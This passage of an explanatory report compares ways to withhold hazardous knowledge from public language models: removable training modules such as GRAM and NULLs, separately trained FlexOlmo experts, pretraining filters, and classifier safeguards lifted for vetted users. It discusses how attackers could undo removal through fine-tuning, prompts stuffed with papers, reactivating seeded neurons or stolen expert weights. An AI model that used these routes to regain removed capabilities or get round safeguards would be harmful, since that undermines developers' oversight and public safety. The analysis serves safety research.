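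Most of this remaining ability comes from general papers and code, not from leaks into the core. The LoRA version with its virology adapter had never trained on the cybersecurity papers but still scored 0.72 on them. Those papers cover networks and operating systems as well as security, so a model can predict much of them without training on them. Lisp is easier to separate because it has its own syntax. A developer who wants to remove virology can expect a result closer to the 0.69 than to the 0.07.

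### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

The scaling experiment with the virology adapter also included GRAM. Larger models in that experiment trained on proportionally more text. The table gives results for five of the seven model sizes, using the profile that keeps virology and removes the other three fields.

| Weights | General text | Virology (kept) | Other fields (removed) | Removed fields after fine-tuning | Same, with filtering |
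|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 200 million | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 800 million | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2 billion | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 5 billion | 0.96 | 1.51 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The ratio on the removed fields falls as the models grow, and GRAM's small disadvantage after fine-tuning disappears at 5 billion weights. But the researchers trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes, so they can't say how much of the difference at those sizes is due to chance.

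The 1.51 on virology is an anomaly. For the 5-billion-weight models, the researchers switched GRAM to updates that mix different kinds of text, which removed the handicap it had at smaller sizes. They did not lower the auxiliary factor to match, so the model benefited far more from the virology text than they had intended. In a check at 200 million weights, with the factor at 1, the switch alone raised GRAM's ratio on kept fields from 0.75 to 1.11. They believe a properly adjusted model at 5 billion weights would score close to filtering and LoRA, which reached 1.01 and 1.05.

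This explanation is convincing, but it means nobody has run GRAM at its largest size with the settings its designers now recommend. A lower factor would probably weaken the virology specialist. It would also expose the core to less of the hazardous text, so the public version should be no worse.

The falling numbers after fine-tuning partly reflect the design of the test. The attacker always gets about half a million tokens from each removed field and can train on them up to 200 times. That amount is more than a fifth of the baseline's training text from the field at the smallest model size, but only about 0.2% at the largest. A real attacker facing a larger model could collect more text.

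A compute ratio also doesn't measure absolute ability. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models are still better at the removed fields than the smaller ones, even though they fall further behind a baseline of their own size. If a model's ability in virology becomes dangerous above some fixed level, a large enough public model might pass that level even with its virology module deleted.

### One training run for sixteen profiles

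Training a separate model for each of the five profiles takes 5*C* of compute, where *C* is the compute needed to pretrain one model. GRAM produces all five from one run, which reduces the compute fivefold. Roland and colleagues shortened GRAM's training slightly to offset its extra weights, so GRAM and the baseline used the same amount of compute.

GRAM's general ability was 0.96. If the shortfall is real, the developer has to train about 4% longer to make it up, which would reduce the saving by adding around $20 million to a $490 million run.

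Because the developer can keep or delete each module, one training run can supply all 16 combinations of the four fields. In the earlier example, the 16 combinations took 16*C* with separate runs and 1.72*C* with a full branch for each. With removable modules, they take about 1.04*C*. These figures exclude post-training and testing.

This only works if modules that trained one at a time can work together. At 800 million weights, Roland and colleagues activated all four GRAM modules at once and did the same with four LoRA adapters:

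| Text | GRAM, all modules active | LoRA, all adapters active |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Lisp | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With only the virology component active, GRAM had scored 0.96 on general text and 0.99 on virology, and LoRA had scored 0.95 on both. The LoRA adapters clearly interfere with one another, while the GRAM modules interfere only slightly. A user who needs several fields would lose some general ability with GRAM, though much less than with LoRA.

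The researchers tested 6 of the 16 profiles: no modules active, each module alone, and all four together. The other 10, with two or three modules active, should fall in between, but a developer would want to test the ones it plans to offer.

They don't know why the modules combine better, but the shape of the added parts is probably not the reason. In a test on a model with 100 million weights, they trained LoRA adapters by the GRAM procedure and small MLP modules by the branching procedure. The results depended on the procedure and hardly at all on the shape. The reason may be that the GRAM core trains along with all four modules and adjusts to them, while an adapter has to fit a frozen base that never trained with any adapter.

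A module can also run at partial strength. Roland and colleagues multiplied one module's output by a number between 0 and 1. As they increased the number, ability in the module's field rose smoothly while general ability stayed the same. This worked for LoRA adapters too. A developer could use it to give some users an intermediate level of access, but only if a half-strength virology module is less dangerous as well as less accurate. A smooth rise in average accuracy doesn't guarantee that it is, since the model might recover the most hazardous facts at low strength.

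As with adapters, one copy of the core can serve everybody. The four modules together add about 197 million weights, equal to a quarter of the original model's weights, and each active module increases computation by about 6%.

### Half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with incomplete labels by removing the labels from half of the data. They used models with 400 million weights, rather than the 800 million of the main comparison. For filtering and LoRA, they treated all the unlabelled text as general, since a developer wouldn't know which parts were hazardous. They trained GRAM on the unlabelled text with the core and all four modules active and learning.

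They then deleted the modules and measured what remained:

| Method | General text | Removed fields | Removed fields after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

GRAM removed the fields much better than either alternative, but fine-tuning cut its lead from 0.25 to 0.09. Much of the extra removal was therefore fairly easy to reverse, which matters a lot if the weights are released and less if the model stays on the developer's servers.

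The researchers found that GRAM also needed a different design to perform well in this test. They shrank the core slightly, to 95% of the size of an ordinary MLP layer, and cut each module from about 10% of that size to 1.25%. A developer with imperfect labels may therefore have to experiment before the method works. Smaller modules would also hold less knowledge. The researchers tested only the version with every module deleted, so it is unclear how good a specialist model this design would produce.

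Filtering may also do better in practice than this comparison suggests. A developer with labels for half its data would normally train a classifier on them and use it to label the rest. Less data would then be unlabelled or wrongly labelled, and it would be a less random selection. Roland and colleagues name such errors as a subject for future research.

### Limits of the evidence

Every GRAM result measures how well the model predicts text, not how well it performs real tasks. For one sentence about latency in a herpes virus, Roland and colleagues found that deleting the virology module raised the loss mainly on specialised words such as "latency" and "viral", and barely changed it on ordinary words. This suggests that the module holds subject knowledge, though they chose the sentence as an illustration.

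The training data also differed from that of a commercial model. Dual-use text was scarce, and each model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, whereas many commercial models train on hundreds or thousands. In a commercial model, a module a tenth as wide as the core might run out of capacity, as an adapter would.

The most important untested step is post-training. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning normally update all the weights, and some of the training examples will involve biology or computer security. If the developer post-trains with the modules active, the core might learn to depend on them or learn some of what they contain. If the developer post-trains without them, the modules may no longer work with the core when they are put back. The developer could extend the routing to post-training, but someone would have to label the examples and show that the method still works.

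GRAM has not been used in any Anthropic product, and the company is "not sure it ever will be." Anthropic doesn't explain this doubt, but the research paper mentions the engineering effort and the complexity that frontier developers may want to avoid. Training one model across tens of thousands of chips depends on every chip doing similar work, which is harder to arrange when different weights are frozen for different batches.

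The case for GRAM over LoRA has also weakened. In an earlier abstract, Roland and colleagues reported that GRAM, then called GR-MoE and tested on models of up to 2 billion weights, preserved capabilities better than LoRA. In the final study, LoRA matched GRAM in the main comparison after the researchers tuned the adapters' data mixture. GRAM still has an advantage when several fields are active or labels are missing, but each of these findings comes from a single experiment.

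Some public claims go further than this evidence. According to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a company newsletter, one of the researchers wrote an opinion piece in *The Wall Street Journal* that proposed a national strategy for open-weight models centred on GRAM. It described a GRAM model as behaving as if it had never learned the dangerous information. The comparison with filtered models supports this claim at small scale, but the filtered models were still fairly good at predicting virology and cybersecurity papers.

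According to the newsletter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. In the same statement, Anthropic called for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. For a GRAM model, that would mean using real tasks to test the version with its modules deleted, after all post-training.

### Models that can relearn what the developer deleted

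Deleting a module removes knowledge from the weights, but a capable model might regain it by searching for papers, by reasoning from what it still knows, or by continuing to learn after release. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues discuss on the forum LessWrong whether GRAM would still be useful in that case.

They first point out that the objection applies equally to data filtering, since GRAM only imitates a filtered model. Their main argument is that a developer who runs the model on its own servers can monitor prompts. If a user fills the prompt with virology papers and asks the model to work out how to build a weapon, the developer can intervene before the model gives a dangerous answer. Making the user supply the knowledge is also at least as safe as having it in the model already, because processing millions of tokens of virology takes extra compute.

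The argument about monitoring is persuasive for closed models, but not for models with open weights. A classifier can recognise a prompt containing fifty papers on viral transmission much more easily than the short, vague request that someone could send to a model that already knows virology.

The argument about compute is weaker. An attacker needs only the papers relevant to one project, not the whole field, and may find them with an ordinary search. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model did almost as well as their unfiltered one when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. The attacker would then need little extra compute.

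Reasoning would let a model recover more of the removed knowledge about software than about virology, where the missing facts come from laboratory measurements. However, a model that can plan and interpret experiments might tell a user how to obtain those facts.

Continual learning is harder to assess because the authors' reply deals mainly with prompts. If a developer lets a public model keep updating its weights from its users' work, the model could gradually relearn a removed field. The developer could filter hazardous material out of that work too, or route it to the removable module as in the original training. Either way, the developer would have to keep labelling data for as long as the model learns.

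### Isolating six million articles instead of four fields

GRAM needs a separate module for each field, which would become impractical with thousands of fields. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) introduces NULLs, a related method for separating many more sources. The method is meant for requests such as a publisher asking a developer to remove one article.

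Each MLP layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 others. Each source gets its own selection of 100 neurons from the pool. The software selects them with a random-number generator seeded with the source's name, so it doesn't have to store millions of lists. On average, two sources share only about one neuron from the pool, but each neuron in the pool serves one source in 80.

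Unlike GRAM, NULLs lets every training text update the shared neurons. Ghosal and colleagues rely on interference from other texts, which tends to make the shared neurons lose a fact that appears in only one article. The article's own neurons change less often and learn the fact first. The loss on that fact is then low, so the shared neurons receive little gradient to learn it.

They trained a model with a billion weights on Wikipedia, treating each of about six million articles as a source. They tested it by comparing the probability it gave the correct answer to a fill-in-the-blank question with the average probability it gave plausible wrong answers. When they replaced an article's neurons with those of the most similar article, the model lost most of the facts found only in the original article and kept those that also appeared elsewhere. A model trained without the article gave much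 the same results. Two methods for removing knowledge after training damaged related facts about as fast as they removed the intended ones.

In a second test, the researchers treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source among 5,000 clusters of web pages. With the neurons assigned to the books inactive, the model predicted the books about as well as a model that had never trained on them. It also relearned them about as fast during fine-tuning as that model learned them, whereas fine-tuning reversed ordinary unlearning within ten steps. The model averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a standard model of the same size.

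This is encouraging for access control, because a well-known series of books is closer to a field than a single article is. But removing an article at its publisher's request leaves in place any facts that also appear elsewhere, and a developer removing virology wants those facts gone too. If each paper counts as a separate source, the shared neurons will learn whatever many papers have in common. The whole field would therefore have to be one source, chosen before training, which makes the design much more like GRAM.

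The developer also could not remove a field afterwards by deleting its articles one at a time. Each article's neurons are selected at random, so setting the neurons of 500 virology articles to zero would disable about 99.8% of the pool. The model would lose most of what it had learned from individual articles on every other subject.

A developer releasing open weights would have to delete the neurons first. Leaving them inactive would be unsafe because the selection depends only on the source's name, so anyone with the code could work out which neurons to activate. Ghosal and colleagues describe deletion, but in their experiments they keep the neurons in place and switch between selections. They also leave open how to post-train such a model without mixing its sources together again.

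## Expert modules trained separately on restricted data

GRAM and NULLs need a developer that has all the training text in one place. Much useful text belongs to owners who can't or won't hand it over, such as hospitals bound by privacy law. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities, proposes that each owner train a module on its own computers and contribute the finished weights instead of the text. Whoever runs the combined model can leave any module out. A laboratory with hazardous biology data could in principle contribute a module this way without the model's developer ever seeing the data.

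### Two earlier designs

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues used the idea of one expert per subject earlier, in *DEMix Layers* (2021). They replaced each MLP layer of a language model with eight experts, one for each source of text, such as medical papers, court opinions or Reddit comments. During training, the label on a document determined which expert processed it, while the attention layers and token embeddings trained on all the documents.

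Gururangan and colleagues then switched off one expert at a time in a model with 512 million weights. Without its medical expert, the model's perplexity on medical papers rose from 12.4 to 18.6. A model retrained without any medical papers scored 21.9, so the shared layers had probably kept some of what the first model learned from those papers. They warn that removing an expert doesn't guarantee that the model fully forgets that expert's subject.

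Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) removed the shared layers in *Branch-Train-Merge*. They trained one seed model on mixed text, copied it, and trained each copy separately on one subject. To use the copies together, they averaged either their predictions or their weights. Deleting a copy removed knowledge of its subject, but only if the seed model had not also trained on that subject. Li and colleagues also started some later copies from an average of earlier ones. If an earlier copy had trained on hazardous data, this would pass its knowledge to later copies, so a developer would have to start every copy from the seed model.

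Roland and colleagues included DEMix in their 2026 tests on children's stories. Its compute ratio was 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the kept topics, far below GRAM's. DEMix has no shared core like GRAM's, so its expert module for aliens has to learn much of ordinary English from about 2% of the stories. The original DEMix experiments avoided this problem because even their smallest source had 700 million words.

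General stories may have scored poorly because they got too little training. The original DEMix gives every expert an equal share of the training. If Roland and colleagues kept that rule, general stories got only a fifth of it, which would fit a ratio of 0.25. A shortage of text doesn't explain the poor score, since general stories covered 44 of the 48 topics.

### Training an expert beside a frozen public model

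FlexOlmo does have a shared core. It starts from a public model with 7 billion weights, which Shi and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens of general web text. That took 512 H100s three days, or about $74,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Each data owner then follows the same steps:

1. Download the public model and copy its MLP layers, so that every layer has two experts, the original and the copy.
2. Freeze the original expert and the attention layers.
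3. Train the copy on the restricted text, with the frozen original running beside it and contributing to the predictions.
4. Send back the trained copy, along with a short list of numbers that determines when the combined model will use it.

Because the original model stays frozen, every expert learns to work with the same public layers, so experts from different owners can work together without having trained together. When Shi and colleagues left out this part of the method, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

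The list of numbers belongs to the router. For each token, the router gives expert *i* the score

*s*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ

where *x* is the model's internal representation of the token and *r*ᵢ is the expert's list. The owner begins with embeddings of sample documents, which are lists of numbers that represent what each document is about. Their average is the starting value of *r*ᵢ, and training then adjusts it. Each expert has competed only with the public one, so a negative number *b*ᵢ makes the router more selective about using it. To merge the experts, the developer simply puts their lists together in one router.

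The layer then combines the outputs of the highest-scoring experts:

output = Σ *w*ᵢ · *M*ᵢ(*x*), with *w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Suppose the public expert scores 2 on a token and the mathematics expert scores 3. Their shares are 0.27 and 0.73. If the public expert produces 1.0 for one output number and the mathematics expert produces 2.0, the layer passes on 1.73. Deleting the mathematics expert makes the layer pass on 1.0, as in the public model.

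*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) had already merged separately trained copies of a model into one model with a router. But it then trained the merged model further, which normally requires one party to have every contributor's text.

### Why an ordinary mixture of experts has no virology expert

Many of the largest models are also mixtures of experts, but their developers train all the experts and the router together. Such a model has no virology expert to delete. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) reports that ordinary experts specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation, so a text on any subject uses most of them. When the researchers kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, scores on academic tests fell by about 10 points.

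The paper's own design makes all the tokens in a document choose from the same limited pool of experts. Groups of experts then specialise in subjects such as mathematics and code, without any labels. Keeping only a quarter of the experts lowers the score by only about 1 point, which helps people who want to run part of a large model on a small computer.

EMO is less suitable for access control because the developer can't decide in advance which subject a group of experts will learn. The tests of EMO also measure how well a small group of experts handles a subject, but a developer who deletes the virology experts needs to know what the remaining experts can do. One expert in EMO runs for every token, so it may learn something about every subject.

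### What the experts added

Shi and colleagues trained the seven experts themselves, rather than having seven real data owners do it. They used news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts, mostly as stand-ins for closed data. The datasets ranged from 10 billion to 202 billion tokens, and each expert trained on 50 billion. The combined model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for each token, because only four of its eight experts run at a time.

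The table gives average scores on 24 tasks for a smaller version with three added experts, and on 31 tasks for the full model.

| Model | Three added experts | Seven added experts |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 42.4 |
| *Branch-Train-MiX* | 40.0 | not tested |
| Branch-train-merge | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 52.4 |
| Ordinary mixture trained on all the text, same compute | 46.3 | not tested |
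| Ordinary mixture trained on all the text, twice the compute | 51.5 | not tested |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to *Branch-Train-MiX*, because Shi and colleagues did its final training on public text only. FlexOlmo's 10% lead over branch-train-merge is clear in both versions. Shi and colleagues also report a 41% improvement over the public model, but these averages give only 30% and 24%. In the full model, more than a third of the total gain comes from mathematics, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5.

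Separate training matched joint training in mathematics but not in code. The smaller FlexOlmo scored 50.7 on mathematics and 17.3 on code, while the ordinary mixture with the same compute scored 49.4 and 22.2.

A specialist for one restricted field would need only the public model and a single expert. Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, tested such pairs using the experts that Ai2 had published. Shi and colleagues had also trained full copies of the public model on the same datasets, without rehearsal. On MMLU, where the public model scores 55.9%, the results were:

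| Restricted text | Full copy trained on it | Public model with one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 29.5% | 53.8% |
| News | 36.4% | 53.9% |
| Academic papers | 33.8% | 54.8% |

The full copies lost much of their general knowledge, while the pairs kept nearly all of it. Keeping the public layers frozen and active seems to preserve general knowledge much as rehearsal does, which is useful for a laboratory that doesn't have the developer's general training data.

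Each expert trained on 5% as many tokens as the public model, so training one takes a little more than 0.05*C*, including the computation for the frozen layers that run beside it. A pair of experts has 11.6 billion weights, so using both when the model is served takes about 60% more computation per token than the public model alone. Each active LoRA adapter or GRAM module added only about 6%.

### Leaving an expert out

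Shi and colleagues removed the news expert to show how an owner could withdraw its data. The model got worse at writing news articles, and its performance on other tasks hardly changed. This gives the owner a strong guarantee, because no other weights were trained on its text.

However, the guarantee doesn't extend to the subject of the text, because deleting an expert can't remove knowledge already in the public model or the other experts. The public model alone scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo, even though the researchers had removed news articles from its training data.

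The same difficulty arises in biology. On questions about biomedical papers, the public model scored 48.1, a full copy trained on academic papers scored 52.0, and a full copy trained on educational text scored 51.7. Deleting the academic expert alone might therefore make little difference. The questions test understanding of papers more than recall, but the results suggest that a developer has to check the data behind every expert for hazardous material.

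Ai2 has withheld the expert trained on educational text, so Pirchert and colleagues had only six experts to work with.

### Recovering the training text from an expert

An owner who shares an expert needs to know whether someone could use it to reconstruct the text it was trained on. To test this, Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and gave the model the first 32 tokens of each. They generated ten continuations per document and counted the document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

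The extraction rate was 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert and 1.6% for a full copy trained on the same data. It was 0.1% even for a public model that had never trained on the mathematics data, because some documents continue in a predictable way. In a test to check that the attack worked, it extracted 60% of the documents from a model that had trained on a small dataset 100 times.

That last figure suggests a problem for hazardous fields, which may have very little text. The WMDP papers contain about 150 million tokens, so if an expert were trained on them for as long as Ai2's experts were trained, it would go through them more than 300 times. A laboratory would have to train its expert for much less time, and probably make it smaller.

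For private or sensitive text, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one document can affect the weights. This works well for patient records, where the owner wants the model to learn general patterns but nothing about individuals. It is less suitable for laboratory protocols, because a specialist may need the specific contents of a single document. Anyone who receives a good virology expert module from a laboratory also gets its capability, even if nobody can extract a single page of the training text from it.

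### Smaller experts, and experts with their own post-training

A full-size expert has 4.3 billion weights, so a model with many experts soon becomes too large for ordinary hardware. Pirchert and colleagues compressed the six public experts into low-rank adapters by keeping only the main differences between each expert's weights and the public weights. Their best version has 10.75 billion weights instead of 33.27 billion and a slightly higher average score (47.2% compared with 45.5%).

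They also found that knowledge needs a much smaller adapter than reasoning. Scores typically peaked at rank 4 on MMLU and at about rank 3,000 on a set of hard reasoning tasks. This might mean a small adapter is enough for virology but not for exploit development. However, the full-size experts in the table above slightly lowered the MMLU score, so low ranks may have done best because they changed the public model least. The mathematics expert, which had improved the model most, was the only one that got worse when compressed.

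This work is part of a Danish project that, according to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), aims to help hospitals, universities and public bodies that can't share their data. But the published experiments reuse Ai2's expert modules, so they don't show how the method works with real closed data.

Post-training is harder to divide among owners. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, gave each its own post-training, and merged them with an existing model. The merged model averaged 49.1, compared with 50.5 for a single model that repeated mid-training and post-training on all the data. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed no other score by more than 2 points. A security specialist that needs frequent updates could benefit from this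 kind of replacement.

But freezing all the shared layers, as FlexOlmo did, no longer worked. With those layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on its own task, compared with 46.4 when training could also change the token embeddings and the output layer. Reinforcement learning required changes to the attention layers as well. Morrison and colleagues therefore let the shared layers change separately for each expert, then averaged the versions.

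Averaging layers across experts weakens the guarantee of access control. If one expert had trained on virology, the averaged layers might keep some of what it learned even after a developer deleted that expert. The developer could merge the public version without that expert, but the public and specialist versions would then have different shared layers and could no longer run from one copy.

Upgrading the model that the experts trained beside also currently means retraining all of them, as Morrison and colleagues note.

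### A secure laboratory as the data owner

This arrangement has little advantage for published virology, because the developer already has the text that its filter removed and could more simply train an adapter on a filtered base. Separate training makes more sense when the data is secret, such as unpublished pathogen experiments or unpatched software flaws. The laboratory that holds the data could train the expert on its own computers and even keep it there, serving vetted users itself.

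Freezing the public weights improves safety because hazardous text can't change them, whereas in GRAM such text sometimes updates the core. But Shi and colleagues didn't design FlexOlmo to keep a capability out of the public model. They removed news and creative writing from its web text, but didn't remove virology or cybersecurity. Deleting an expert would leave any knowledge of those fields already in the public model, so the developer has to filter that model's training data first, as in O'Brien's plan.

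None of these projects trained an expert alongside a hazard-filtered model. The frozen attention layers of such a model would have been trained on little or no virology text, so the expert might learn less. The large gain in mathematics is encouraging, because the public model was very weak at it and its attention layers were also frozen.

The developer also has to filter out a subject without seeing the laboratory's examples of it. In an optional step of FlexOlmo, Shi and colleagues trained a small classifier for each owner to distinguish that owner's text from public text, then used it to find similar public documents for tuning the router. A laboratory could train such a classifier and send it to the developer as a filter, though it would need to be very accurate. The FlexOlmo classifiers were right more than 95% of the time, but wrongly flagging even 5% of the public collection would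 discard almost 120 billion tokens. Distinguishing dangerous virology from ordinary virology is also harder than distinguishing news from other web pages.

The laboratory needs the public model's weights and enough computing power to train an expert. It can download the weights if the model is open, but the developer of a closed model may be as reluctant to share its weights as the laboratory is to share its data. Training one of Ai2's experts takes roughly 2,000 H100-hours, or $4,000, but an expert for a frontier model would need hardware that few biology laboratories own.

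The developer and the laboratory can't fully check each other's work. The developer can't inspect the data used to train the expert, so it has to rely on testing how the combined model behaves. If the laboratory serves the specialist itself, the developer can't monitor its use either. The laboratory also has to keep the expert's weights from being stolen. At two bytes per weight, one of Ai2's experts takes up less than 9 gigabytes, and anyone who copied a virology expert of that size could attach it to the downloaded public model.

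## One unfiltered model with safeguards that vetted users can have lifted

In every scheme described so far, the public model lacks some knowledge that the specialist model has. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers can instead train a single model on everything, block hazardous answers for the public, and lift some of the blocks for approved users. Anthropic offers its most capable models this way, so any two-model scheme has to improve on this arrangement.

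### One model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. It gave access only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. In June the company released the next model to the public as Claude Fable 5, and to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic described the two as the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos 5.

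Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, which came out in September, confirms that Fable and Mythos share "identical model weights". *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says the same of the current version. Fable's weights therefore contain the same virology knowledge as Mythos's.

The difference is in the classifiers that run alongside the model. When one of them flags a request to Fable as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model from the Claude Opus line answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic relaxes the biology safeguards on an approved biologist's account and leaves the others running.

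Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two programmes for approved users, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. In 2025, when Anthropic first exempted some users from its output classifiers, it manually checked whether their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure.

Any customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan can also use Mythos indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs. These customers get the results of an advanced security capability but can't ask the model for whatever they like.

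It is less clear what the shared model learned in training. In describing its training data, Anthropic mentions filtering and classification only in general terms and does not disclose whether it removed any hazardous text. Mythos may therefore not be strictly unfiltered, though it certainly knows biology. Anthropic judges that version 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It believes, with some uncertainty, that the model still can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

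OpenAI has a similar programme for security work, called Trusted Access for Cyber. It also has a model named GPT-6 Cyber, which appears next to Mythos in the benchmark results on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The name doesn't show how GPT-6 Cyber differs from the public GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI might have trained it further on security text, which would make it a branch, or trained it to refuse less, or relaxed the safeguards around the same weights. Only further training on security text would give vetted users knowledge that the public model lacks.

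### How much the public version loses

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, explains that the company could have held the model back for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier, but chose to release it early with a crude one so that people in other fields could use it. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any safeguard, but much of the disruption fell on biology users. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

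The August update cut the number of biology requests that went to the older model by about 85%. To do this, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data made from the rules.

The August update mostly benefited patients, students and doctors. Fable could now interpret a laboratory result or explain a symptom, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, so the update probably changed very little for the researcher working on Lassa fever. Legitimate requests are hard to separate from dangerous ones in these fields. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen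 it protects against.

The safeguards can also make the public version worse at ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they have the same weights. When a classifier flagged one of Fable 5.1's tasks as involving cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 finished it. With version 5.2, the gap on a related test of scientific work was under one percentage point (75.3% against 74.6%). Because the tests differ, we can't tell from these figures how much the classifiers improved between versions.

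Sending a request to an older model is a mild form of the two-model idea, except that the public's second model is weaker in general rather than filtered. This protects the public only to the extent that the older model is less capable in the hazardous field or has its own safeguards. Models from different Anthropic product lines sometimes have similar capabilities. For example, on a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scores 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 scores 82.6% with its safeguards off.

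### Anthropic's experiment with filtering

Anthropic had tried filtering before it settled on this arrangement. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on all the data and one without documents that a classifier judged harmful. The filtering targeted knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool, so both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents.

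The researchers compared six ways of finding the harmful documents, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet about each document. No labelled examples existed, so they had Claude write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 on these examples, where 1 means no mistakes, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over all the pretraining data would have cost too much.

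As a compromise, the small model flagged documents and the large one checked them. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered model. Chen and colleagues suspect that the filter failed because real documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote. A classifier's score on a test set is evidently a poor guide to how much ability the filter will remove.

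The small model alone worked better. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Guessing gives 25%, so the share of the above-chance score that survived was

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter removed a third of the model's measurable harmful knowledge. At the chosen threshold, performance did not drop significantly in general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics, or harmless chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues noticed that a filter that was too aggressive mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology.

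The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so it had little hazardous knowledge to remove, and a reduction of a third is a small change. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized. They did not test whether fine-tuning, or hazardous text in the prompt, would restore the ability, and left both questions for later work.

### Why Anthropic preferred classifiers

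In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on the social network X why the company had decided against filtering as its defence against chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that filtering is attractive because nobody has to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights if a model can't help with a dangerous subject.

But removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects. Broader filters gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but that a filter strong enough to work would probably have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry. The resulting model would be much less useful to science, and it wasn't clear to Anthropic that the added safety was worth that loss.

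Wei also objected that models increasingly use tools to search for information and do their own research, so what they learned in training matters less. Anthropic had tried to filter this kind of material too but still did not get enough assurance. Classifiers can cover a new threat or a newly discovered jailbreak without a new pretraining run.

Wei gave no numbers, and O'Brien responded mostly by listing what was missing. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had used a simple list of banned words or a filter with several stages, how much harmless biology the model lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, and whether the tests resembled a textbook exam or were realistic tasks designed by experts. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had run all these experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

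O'Brien asked what Anthropic had put in place of the removed documents, because in the *Deep Ignorance* project, replacing filtered documents with extra general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If Anthropic used unrelated text instead, its broad filters may have harmed the model's scientific knowledge more than necessary.

O'Brien disagreed mainly about who needs the knowledge. Wei's objection about science depends on one model having to serve everybody, but O'Brien's branching plan gives the few scientists who need the removed biology their own model.

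Branching doesn't answer the objection about tools, though, since a filtered model can still use hazardous text that a search brings into its prompt. One reader argued that even with a perfect filter, the developer would need a way to stop a model from looking up dangerous material and reasoning about it. The reader asked why a developer with a monitor good enough to do that would filter at all.

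For a closed model, this is the most serious argument against filtering, but it isn't conclusive. Misuse is easier for a monitor to detect if the user first has to supply the missing material, and a filter still gives some protection when the monitor fails. How much protection depends on how much a capable model can work out from general knowledge.

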